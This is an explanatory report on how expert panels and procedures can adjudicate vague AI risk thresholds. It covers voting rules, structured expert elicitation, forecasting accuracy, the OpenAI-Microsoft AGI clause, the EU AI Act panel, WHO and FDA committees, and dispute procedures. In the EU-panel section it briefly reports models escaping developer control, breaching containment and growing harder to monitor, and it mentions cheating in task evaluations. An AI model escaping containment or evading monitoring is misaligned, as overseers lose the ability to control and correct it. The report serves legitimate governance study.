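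The Forecasting Research Institute used a vote differently when it asked panelists about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. But according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked panelists whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The vote gives the forecast a clear resolution. However, the forecast is about the vote's own result, which the vote can't get wrong, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the majority will have applied the definition correctly.

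### Two conditions and three votes

A panel can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose three panelists apply OpenAI's reading from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, under which a model needs misalignment safeguards only if it meets two conditions:

| Member | High cyber capability? | Long-range autonomy? | Both, so safeguards needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
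| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A panel that votes by majority on each question can find that a model meets each of two conditions and also that it doesn't meet both. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) called it the discursive dilemma. They proved that no procedure, majority voting or any other, can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and still guarantee complete and consistent group views.

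The panel could vote on each condition and let those votes determine the verdict, in which case this model needs the safeguards. The published reasons would then support the verdict, and the developer would know which finding to challenge. However, most members may disagree with the result. List and Pettit show that, with three conditions, each condition can pass by two votes to one even though every member rejects the conclusion.

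If the panel votes only on the conclusion, the safeguards won't apply to the model. That verdict reflects the members' overall opinions, but the panel can't give a majority view on each condition without contradicting it. A developer with a similar model would learn little from the verdict.

The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose nine independent members judge each condition separately and are right 65% of the time on each. If the model meets both conditions, voting on the conditions correctly finds a crossing 69% of the time. Voting on the conclusion does so only 32% of the time, because a member has to be right about both conditions to vote yes. If the model meets just one condition, voting on the conditions wrongly declares a crossing 14% of the time, compared with 3% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the conditions looks better when missing a danger would do great harm.

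A panel can also let a chair resolve contradictions, or talk until members' views are close enough that none arise. Or it can require a larger majority. If the panel votes on two conditions and a conclusion, it can prevent contradictions by accepting only what more than two-thirds of members support. A panel of nine would then need seven votes on each point and might leave some undecided. The panel should choose its rule before anyone votes, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours which side.

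### Delphi, IDEA and performance weighting

Collecting probabilities from panel members preserves information that is lost in a vote. If five members think there is a 51% chance that a model has crossed a threshold and the other four think there is a 1% chance, the panel would vote five to four that it has, even though the average probability is only 29%. Researchers have developed several methods for collecting and combining such estimates.

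In the Delphi method, experts read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where they agree, where they differ and the outliers' reasons. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates stop changing much. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), whereas OpenAI made its determination on Astra in 25 days.

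The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is similar to Delphi but shorter. Each member studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The group sees the anonymous answers and discusses them to share evidence and clear up ambiguous words. Members don't have to agree, and each then privately gives a second set of estimates, which the facilitator combines mathematically.

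Researchers have already tried this on AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imaginary model could solve and asked them to estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks links test scores to estimates of danger. The method is laborious. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used nine experts, and a single ransomware scenario with ten risk factors and five tasks required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

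*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that the IDEA protocol has helped groups accurately predict which research findings other scientists could replicate. People who developed the protocol wrote that paper, but replication is a fair test because the predictions can eventually be checked against results. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* also reports that the protocol performed well against prediction markets in early studies.

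Both methods can give a poor judge as much influence as a good one. More confident people are no more accurate on average, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, so confidence is little help in telling good judges from poor ones. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's Classical Model tests the experts instead. Alongside the real questions, they answer about ten calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts are overconfident if the ranges they are 90% sure of contain the truth only four times out of ten. But ranges that always run from zero to 100% are uninformative, even though they are never wrong. Cooke therefore multiplies a score for statistical accuracy by a score for informativeness, and gives more weight to experts with higher products.

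Suppose expert A earns three times the weight of expert B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that a model would double novices' success rate, and B thinks the chance is 20%. The weighted average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, compared with a plain average of 40%.

There is good evidence that experts need testing. In 33 studies between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that weighting experts by their performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of those studies. But that comparison is biased toward performance weights because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, compared with a simple average of the experts' middle estimates, combining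 the experts' full ranges reduced prediction error by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights. Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, and some scholars dispute that performance weights help.

A panel assessing an AI model could draw calibration questions from past test results and laboratory trials, but whoever writes them must not give any member an advantage. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes an 18-expert panel on the spread of an oyster parasite. Two specialists helped write its 15 calibration questions and therefore could not join. Calibration works only for questions of fact, since nobody can mark an expert's answer about what "significant" means.

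*Scalable Delphi* proposes replacing the human panelists with language models. This could make a months-long process short enough for a developer to repeat for every model. But nine copies of one model have the same training and much the same blind spots, so their agreement might provide little more evidence than a single vote.

### How well do AI experts forecast?

People who understand AI have often underestimated how quickly it would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for four AI questions. On average, experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and superforecasters had assigned 9.7%.

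| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% chance of the outcome | 2.3% chance of the outcome | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
| Matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | Most said after 2030 | Most said after 2030 | OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025 |
| Best score on a set of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 60% by 2030, among the most optimistic quarter | GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
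| Longest task done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 from the programming question that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented under the post that the hard set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct answers. That result alone would be weak evidence, but the other questions support the same conclusion.

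Averaging can't remove an error that most of the panel shares. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than simply extending existing trends. A panel should therefore look at the trend before it gives its own estimates, and explain any departure from it.

Many determinations about a finished model contain a forecast, which is likely to be harder than judging what the model has already done. In Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6, for instance, staff looked three months ahead. A panel that habitually underestimates progress will tend to place such a model below the threshold, and testers may later prove the panel wrong by finding a better way to use the model. Forecasting is difficult partly because abilities can appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding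 large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step.

The virology result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The study also shows how a panel could prepare for a threshold before any model reaches it. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Experts were poor at predicting when AI would do so, but a test could show that it had. A developer that had adopted this result as a threshold would have known in April 2025 that o3 had crossed it.

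The estimate of 1.5% is much harder to check, and a good forecasting record may not show whose estimate to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term catastrophic risks. Discussion didn't bring the experts and superforecasters to agreement either, although the organisers had expected them to converge and offered prizes for accuracy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 9%.

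## How have expert panels judged vague thresholds in practice?

Companies and governments have asked expert panels to judge vague thresholds. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to have a panel verify whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been reached, and the European Union has a scientific panel on AI. These panels are the closest to the subject but have almost no record of decisions. The World Health Organization's emergency committees and the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have been judging vague thresholds for much longer.

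### OpenAI, Microsoft and the AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under their agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 onwards. OpenAI's charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose a model writes software better than any engineer but can't run a warehouse. Whether it outperforms humans at "most" valuable work depends on whether you count occupations, hours or wages, and the charter doesn't specify which.

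*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model, and use the declaration to escape or renegotiate their deal.

The companies had apparently tried a numerical threshold first. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, which described an agreement from the previous year. According to Willison, OpenAI would achieve AGI under the agreement only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Because the test was the *ability* to generate profit, OpenAI could have claimed to meet it before earning the money, and someone would then have had to judge a sales forecast. Profit also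 depends on prices, competition and the cost of chips, so the same model could count as AGI in a year of weak competition and fall short in a price war.

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, under which OpenAI would still make the declaration but an independent expert panel would have to verify it (OpenAI, 2025). Nolan called this a win for Microsoft, since OpenAI could no longer decide the question alone.

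A good deal of money depended on the verdict. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier. Putting dates on some of the rights limited what either company could lose from a bad verdict.

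The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the announcement did not clearly define AGI, give criteria for the panel or name its members. It added that OpenAI's leaders wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 but said they would define what that meant when the time came. It concluded that the companies with the most at stake would make the decision themselves.

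That conclusion may be too strong, because a contract can contain unpublished terms. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, so they did have both. But outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion figure was still in force, who would appoint the panel, how many members had to agree, or whether OpenAI could declare AGI again a month after the panel ruled against it. Whoever settled those terms could have influenced the result as much as the evidence did. A panel of economists told to apply a profit test might disagree with a panel of computer scientists told to apply the charter, even about the same model.

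The panel apparently never had a case to judge. On 27 April 2026, six months after creating it, the companies changed their agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

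The companies had found that they didn't need the threshold. They wanted to divide revenue, and they could do that with a date and a cap, without deciding what counts as AGI. Parties to a safety dispute can replace a threshold less easily. They could agree on a pause of fixed length, but reaching the end date would not show whether the model was safe to release.

Because the clause was a commercial threshold, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and the panel was there to stop it from declaring too soon. With a safety threshold, a developer usually has a reason to deny that its model has crossed. If a safety panel could act only after the developer had declared a crossing, as this one could, it would never review the cases that matter most, those in which the developer denies a crossing.

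### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The panel advises on which models carry systemic risk and how to test them. It can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without waiting for a developer to act.

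Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission chooses up to 60 panel members from people who answer a public call, for renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, each country in the EU or the wider European Economic Area gets one to three members, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish declarations of interest, which also cover close family.

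Of the 60 experts on the European Commission's list, 11 come from outside the EEA, one fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. The ban on ties to providers applies during the term of office, so former employees can serve. That is probably wise, because few people know how frontier models are built without having worked with a developer. The limit on nationality is a bigger drawback, because much of the experience in testing these models is in the United States and Britain. But national governments may be more willing to accept a panel that includes their own experts.

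The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions include the vague phrase "high-impact capabilities". The alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

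The "reason to suspect" standard makes the members' task easier because they can vote for an alert without agreeing on where the threshold is. Two experts may disagree about how capable a model must be before its capabilities count as high-impact, yet both may see enough in its test results to want the AI Office to investigate.

An alert needs a simple majority of the members, which means 31 votes on a full panel of 60. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which members who don't object count as agreeing. Whether this rule applies could affect the result more than the evidence does. Suppose ten members support an alert, five oppose it and 45 don't reply. The alert would pass by 55 to five under the silence rule, but would fall 21 votes short without it.

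Members may also have to vote on evidence they haven't seen. If the panel wants confidential documents from a developer, a third of its members (20 of 60) must authorise the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the member leading the task and up to two colleagues may read them. This protects trade secrets and reduces the danger of a leak, but the other members would have to rely on these readers, whose mistakes could mislead the whole panel.

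The Commission has few obligations when it receives an alert. Under Article 90, it "may" use its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting measures from the provider. The implementing regulation requires the AI Office to evaluate the alert and decide within two weeks of receiving a complete one. The Office then either launches measures, after informing the board of national representatives, or closes the alert. It can ask for more information at any point before it decides, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk. The next section describes that separate procedure.

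According to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the Commission was counting in July 2025 on the panel's alerts to help monitor models until August 2026, when the AI Office would gain full investigative powers. But the Commission took applications until mid-September and did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of the twelve months before August 2026.

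Since then the panel has mainly given advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control, and afterwards contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every time a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

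The panel had probably not issued a qualified alert by late November 2026, since neither the Commission's report of the panel's 23 November meeting nor its main page on the panel mentions one. The implementing regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be public, apart from confidential material, but it doesn't mention alerts by name. It also doesn't require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert.

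### The World Health Organization and "extraordinary" outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) also has experts advise and an official decide, and has used this arrangement publicly many times. Under its International Health Regulations of 2005, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an "extraordinary event" that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

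Each part of the definition leaves room for argument. Almost any outbreak near a border *may* require a coordinated response, and the regulations don't say how unusual an event must be to count as extraordinary. Before deciding, the director-general must consider the advice of an emergency committee, whose members he chooses from a roster of experts. The committee normally works by consensus and meets in private, and WHO publishes a statement afterwards.

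WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when the virus had already reached several countries outside China. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said that the members were almost evenly divided. Some thought it was too early to declare an emergency, and the committee complained in its statement that the choice was "restrictive" and "binary". The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, didn't declare an emergency. The committee met again on 30 January, when WHO knew of 83 cases in 18 countries outside China. It agreed that the outbreak now met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency the same day.

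The delay lasted a week, and new facts ended the disagreement without anyone having to define "extraordinary". In 2021, an independent review requested by WHO's member states concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also found that many countries did little in the weeks after the declaration. WHO's recommendations don't bind governments, so an earlier declaration might not have changed much by itself.

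Emergency committees have also considered the consequences of a declaration, which aren't part of the definition. In June 2019, when Ebola had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo into Uganda, the acting chair of that outbreak's committee said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, since other countries might close their borders or restrict trade. WHO declared an emergency a month later. An AI panel could also weigh consequences without noticing. If its members knew a finding would stop a company's training run, some might demand stronger evidence before calling a model's help "significant".

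The committee on mpox advised against declaring an emergency in June 2022. It met again on 21 July, when WHO had reports of about 14,500 cases from 72 countries, but could not agree. Tedros later told reporters that nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. He declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support.

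WHO published the arguments on both sides. Supporters of a declaration thought the outbreak met the definition and that WHO had a duty to use every tool it had. Opponents pointed out that the illness was mostly mild, that cases were concentrated among men who have sex with men, and that a declaration might add to the stigma these men faced. Better data could have shown how severe the disease was and how fast it was spreading, but not how to weigh stigma against a faster response. An accountable official is arguably better placed to make that choice than a committee of virologists. But Tedros had also chosen the experts he overruled, so WHO's members had to trust his judgement in both selecting the committee and overruling it.

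In January 2020, the WHO committee asked for an intermediate level of alert, so that it could warn governments without declaring a full emergency. Negotiators later considered adding one but left it out. Instead, in June 2024, WHO's member states added a level above the existing one, the "pandemic emergency", which has been in force since September 2025. It applies to an emergency that, among other things, is overwhelming health systems in several countries or is at high risk of doing so. A committee divided over an early outbreak therefore still has to choose between declaring a full emergency and not declaring one, as it did in January 2020.

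AI developers have been freer to add lower levels, such as Google DeepMind's early warning levels. With a lower level in place, each disagreement matters less, because a panel that is unsure about the main threshold can still require some action.

### The FDA and "substantial evidence"

The FDA's advisory committees have the longest record of the four, and researchers can count how often the agency follows their advice. Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. This definition still leaves a lot to judgement when one trial succeeds and another fails.

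In difficult cases the FDA can ask a committee of outside specialists for advice. The agency writes the questions and circulates briefing papers, the company presents its case, and members of the public can speak. The committee members then vote at the same time, so that nobody can copy a senior colleague, and explain their votes aloud. The agency doesn't have to follow the result.

The FDA usually follows the advice of its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) examined committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency's action matched the advice 88% of the time. The agency approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported, but withheld approval from only 67% of those they opposed. In an earlier study covering 2008 to 2015, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the agency departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time.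 The rate depends on the period and on what counts as a departure.

A high rate of agreement between the FDA and its committees doesn't show that the committees changed many decisions, because the FDA looks at the same trials and might have reached the same conclusions alone. The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a committee, and it has sent fewer over time. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

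The best-known departure concerns aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen, its maker, stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. The fuller data from one trial showed that patients on a high dose had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

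The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 under a different standard, accelerated approval, which requires an effect on a measurable sign of disease that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The drug clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency decided this was enough, provided Biogen ran another trial. The committee had considered whether the drug affected amyloid, but nobody had asked it whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. FDA staff had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. Three committee members resigned over the approval.

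The agency had some reason for its view of amyloid. A similar drug, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a large trial that reported its results in 2022, and the following year a committee voted six to zero that the trial confirmed a benefit. Biogen gave up aducanumab in 2024. But even if the FDA was right about the science, it asked its experts one vague question and then decided the case on another. An AI developer could easily do the same. It might ask a panel whether a model "significantly helps" novices to make a weapon, be told that it does, and then release the model because its safeguards keep the overall risk acceptable. That decision could be sound, but the panel would not have judged whether the overall risk was acceptable.

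People know all this about aducanumab because the FDA published the questions put to the panel, the votes, the later memos on the approval, and the briefing papers, which included a dissent by its own statistical reviewer. Anyone could see from these documents that the question had changed between the vote and the approval.

### How the four compare

| Panel | Its mandate | Force of its view | Speed | What the public sees |
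|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel | To verify a declaration of AGI by OpenAI | Verification would have ended payments and some rights | No published deadline, and apparently no cases | No criteria, members or reasons |
| EU scientific panel | To advise, and to warn when it has reason to suspect a systemic risk | The AI Office must evaluate an alert but can close it | The AI Office has two weeks once an alert is complete | Members, interests, rules, and opinions that are not confidential |
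| WHO emergency committees | To advise whether an outbreak is an international emergency | The director-general must consider the advice but can depart from it | Eight days from the first COVID-19 meeting to the declaration | A statement after each meeting, but usually no count of votes |
| FDA advisory committees | To answer the agency's questions, often about whether a drug works | The agency can depart from the vote | Seven months from the vote on aducanumab to the decision | Briefing papers, each member's vote, and transcripts |

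Only one of the four panels would have issued a verdict that took effect without anyone else's approval, and the public knew least about that panel. The other three advise an official who is responsible for the decision. This suits a vague threshold fairly well, because the experts can say what the evidence shows while the official decides how much risk to accept. The official can still ignore good advice, but will have more to explain if the advice is public. The FDA's transcripts are more useful for holding officials to account than WHO's short statements.

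An AI panel would work under somewhat different conditions from any of the other panels. A drug stays the same while a committee considers it, and the FDA can wait months because the company can't sell the drug in the meantime. An AI model can gain abilities from new tools or better prompting after the panel has voted, and its developer may want to release it within days. Seven months after a vote, the model would probably no longer be the newest one. WHO's committees work at a more suitable speed, but doctors in many countries can report cases of a disease independently, whereas most of the evidence about an unreleased AI model comes from its developer, which also controls who may test it.

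The health panels also get better feedback than an AI panel would. New cases showed within a week that the coronavirus was spreading between countries, and a later trial can show whether a drug works. If an AI panel finds that a model is over a weapons threshold and the developer restricts it, nobody will learn whether an attack would have happened without the restriction. If the panel clears the model and no attack follows, it may have been right or just lucky. The panel could work for years without learning whether it tends to be too strict or too lenient, and a mistaken clearance could do far more harm than approving a drug that doesn't work.

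## How can an agreed procedure settle a dispute without an agreed definition?

People who can't agree on what "significantly helps" means may still agree on who decides whether a model does so, what evidence they look at, when they must answer and who can overturn them. These rules make up a dispute procedure, and like definitions, they are easier to agree on before anyone knows which model they will affect. A procedure can also require a committee's vote and the final decision to address the same question. No rule required this at the FDA, so the agency was able to approve aducanumab on a question that its committee had never considered.

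### Does a procedure find the answer or make it?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice by whether a right result exists apart from the procedure and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. His example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake. Equal shares are fair, and a group can get them by making the person who cuts the cake take the last piece. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice, because the right result is to convict the defendant only if he is guilty, and even a careful court sometimes gets this wrong. Gambling is pure procedural justice. There is no correct amount for each gambler to take home, so any result is fair if the bets were fair and nobody cheated.

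A dispute over a threshold is partly about facts, as a trial is. A procedure can reach the wrong answer about whether a model can break into a hospital's network without help, for example. But suppose everyone accepts that the model succeeds in seven attempts out of 20, and the threshold applies to models that succeed "reliably". If this is a borderline case, there may be no right answer until the procedure produces a ruling.

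Not every fair method would do. A coin toss is fair to both sides, but nobody would want the safeguards on a dangerous model to depend on one. Rawls's idea of quasi-pure procedural justice, which he applied to legislation, fits better. People often can't tell which of several economic policies is the most just. Rawls thought that any policy within the acceptable range is just if a legislature properly enacts it. Evidence about a model similarly limits which rulings are acceptable. If a model can only write convincing scam emails, a ruling that it can attack well-defended systems by itself is wrong, however carefully the judges followed the rules. In a borderline case, either ruling is acceptable if the judges reached it properly.

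### The parts of a procedure

The procedure needs a trigger, such as a notification from the developer, a high test score, an incident or a complaint. The rules must also specify who has standing, the right to bring a complaint. When the Midas Project objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, it could go to the press, but OpenAI had no duty to answer. If only developers have standing, nobody can challenge a developer that denies its model has crossed the threshold, but if everyone has it, rivals can use complaints to delay each other's releases. One compromise is to give standing to regulators, licensed testers and the developer's employees, and let others bring their evidence to one of them.

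People who would lose from a restriction may also have relevant knowledge. In June, ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that cybersecurity executives had asked the government to lift its directive against Anthropic's models because they thought the directive could help America's adversaries. People who use a model for cyber defence may know things about its value that its developer and the government don't.

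The developer then receives a notice that identifies the version of the model, the wording of the threshold, the alleged facts and the consequence the complainant wants. Without these details, the developer would have to defend itself against a general claim that its model is too dangerous.

Independent testers need access to the model without its filters, along with the tools and computing power that the developer's own testers had. With less, they would be less able to draw out the model's capabilities. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

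Both sides then exchange their evidence. Each should have to hand over unfavourable results as well as the ones it relies on, as parties to a lawsuit often must. At the end, they should list the facts they agree on and the ones they still dispute, preferably without using the disputed word, as in Chalmers's test.

Joint tests can settle some of the remaining facts. Daniel Kahneman popularised the term "adversarial collaboration" for research in which opponents design a study together. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did this in the 1980s, after getting conflicting results on whether people are more committed to goals they help to set. Their colleague Edwin Locke mediated, and they traced much of the conflict to their instructions. Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained the reasons for them. Two teams testing an AI model could differ in equally small ways,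 such as how long they let it work.

Before testing an AI model, the two sides would agree on the tasks, time limits, tools and definition of success, and write down their predictions. An agreement on how to count cheating would have given METR one estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of three. Joint work has been less successful on broader questions. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, but eight weeks of discussion barely changed either group's view of the long-term risk. Joint tests are therefore better suited to settling disputes about what a model can do now than about what might follow from it.

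At the hearing, the decision-makers question both sides, and each side hears the other's answers. The decision-makers can close the session to the public to discuss details that would help an attacker. Their written decision should give the facts they found, how they interpreted the threshold, and what evidence would have changed the result. If the threshold has several conditions, the rules should specify beforehand whether the decision-makers vote on each condition or only on the conclusion.

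A deadline keeps either side from winning by delay, provided that the rules specify what happens if the decision-makers miss it. For example, if a missed deadline counts as permission to release the model, the developer gains from every postponement.

Rawls's distinction helps decide what an appeal should cover. An appeal body should correct serious factual mistakes and breaches of the rules. It should not overturn a reasonable reading of a vague word just because it would have preferred another, since choosing again between two acceptable readings causes delay without improving accuracy. Evidence that appears after the decision should go into a separate request for reassessment.

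Finally, the decision can serve as a precedent for similar cases. English and American courts gave meaning to "reasonable care" this way, case by case. A developer that can read ten past decisions on "significant" help can judge much better whether its own model provides it, even though nobody has defined the word.

### Article 52 of the EU's AI Act

Article 52 contains many of these parts. It sets out how the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model belongs in the category with systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes such capabilities based on training compute, so a developer can often tell before training ends that its model will meet the condition. In the notification, the developer may include "sufficiently substantiated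 arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the category.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria for such a designation include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after a refusal. Article 52 doesn't mention reassessment for a developer whose arguments failed at the notification stage.

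Other parts of EU law fill some of the gaps. Before deciding, the Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, and it must give reasons for its decision. The company can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer the company's arguments, and outside critics have no formal role unless they can persuade the Commission or the panel to act.

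The Commission has already used a similar procedure on large technology companies. Under the Digital Markets Act, it presumes that a service with enough users is an important gateway between businesses and customers, but the company can argue otherwise. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, but rejected them for TikTok. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, challenged the decision in the General Court and lost in July 2024. The case took eight months even under the court's faster procedure, and many AI developers would have released a successor to a disputed model in that time.

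### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs several agencies to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This wording leaves room for dispute over whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models meet it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini and Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* both interpret it as giving the director the final say on individual models too.

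The order provides no appeal and states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold. The public also gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Secrecy has a purpose, since a published cyber test could show attackers which skills to look for and let developers train their models to fail it. The government could still show the test to a few of the developer's representatives who have security clearance, or explain a result after it retires the test.

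These gaps matter less because participation is voluntary and a designation cannot stop a release. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence or advance approval. A developer that disagrees with the NSA can therefore release its model anyway, although it might hesitate after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic.

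The agencies had until 1 August to set up the tests and the voluntary framework. The order doesn't require them to publish the threshold, the results or a list of covered models, so outsiders might never hear of a dispute. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September, is also voluntary. Amodei said it included a call for steps similar to the embedded evaluators at Anthropic.

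| Part of the procedure | Article 52 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The developer's notification, the Commission's own initiative or a panel alert | The developer's decision to take part |
| Who decides | The European Commission | The director of the NSA, on the usual reading |
| Does the developer know the criteria? | Yes, though some are vague | Not necessarily, because the tests are classified |
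| Can it argue its case? | Yes, in writing | The order doesn't provide for this |
| Deadline for a decision | None in the article | None |
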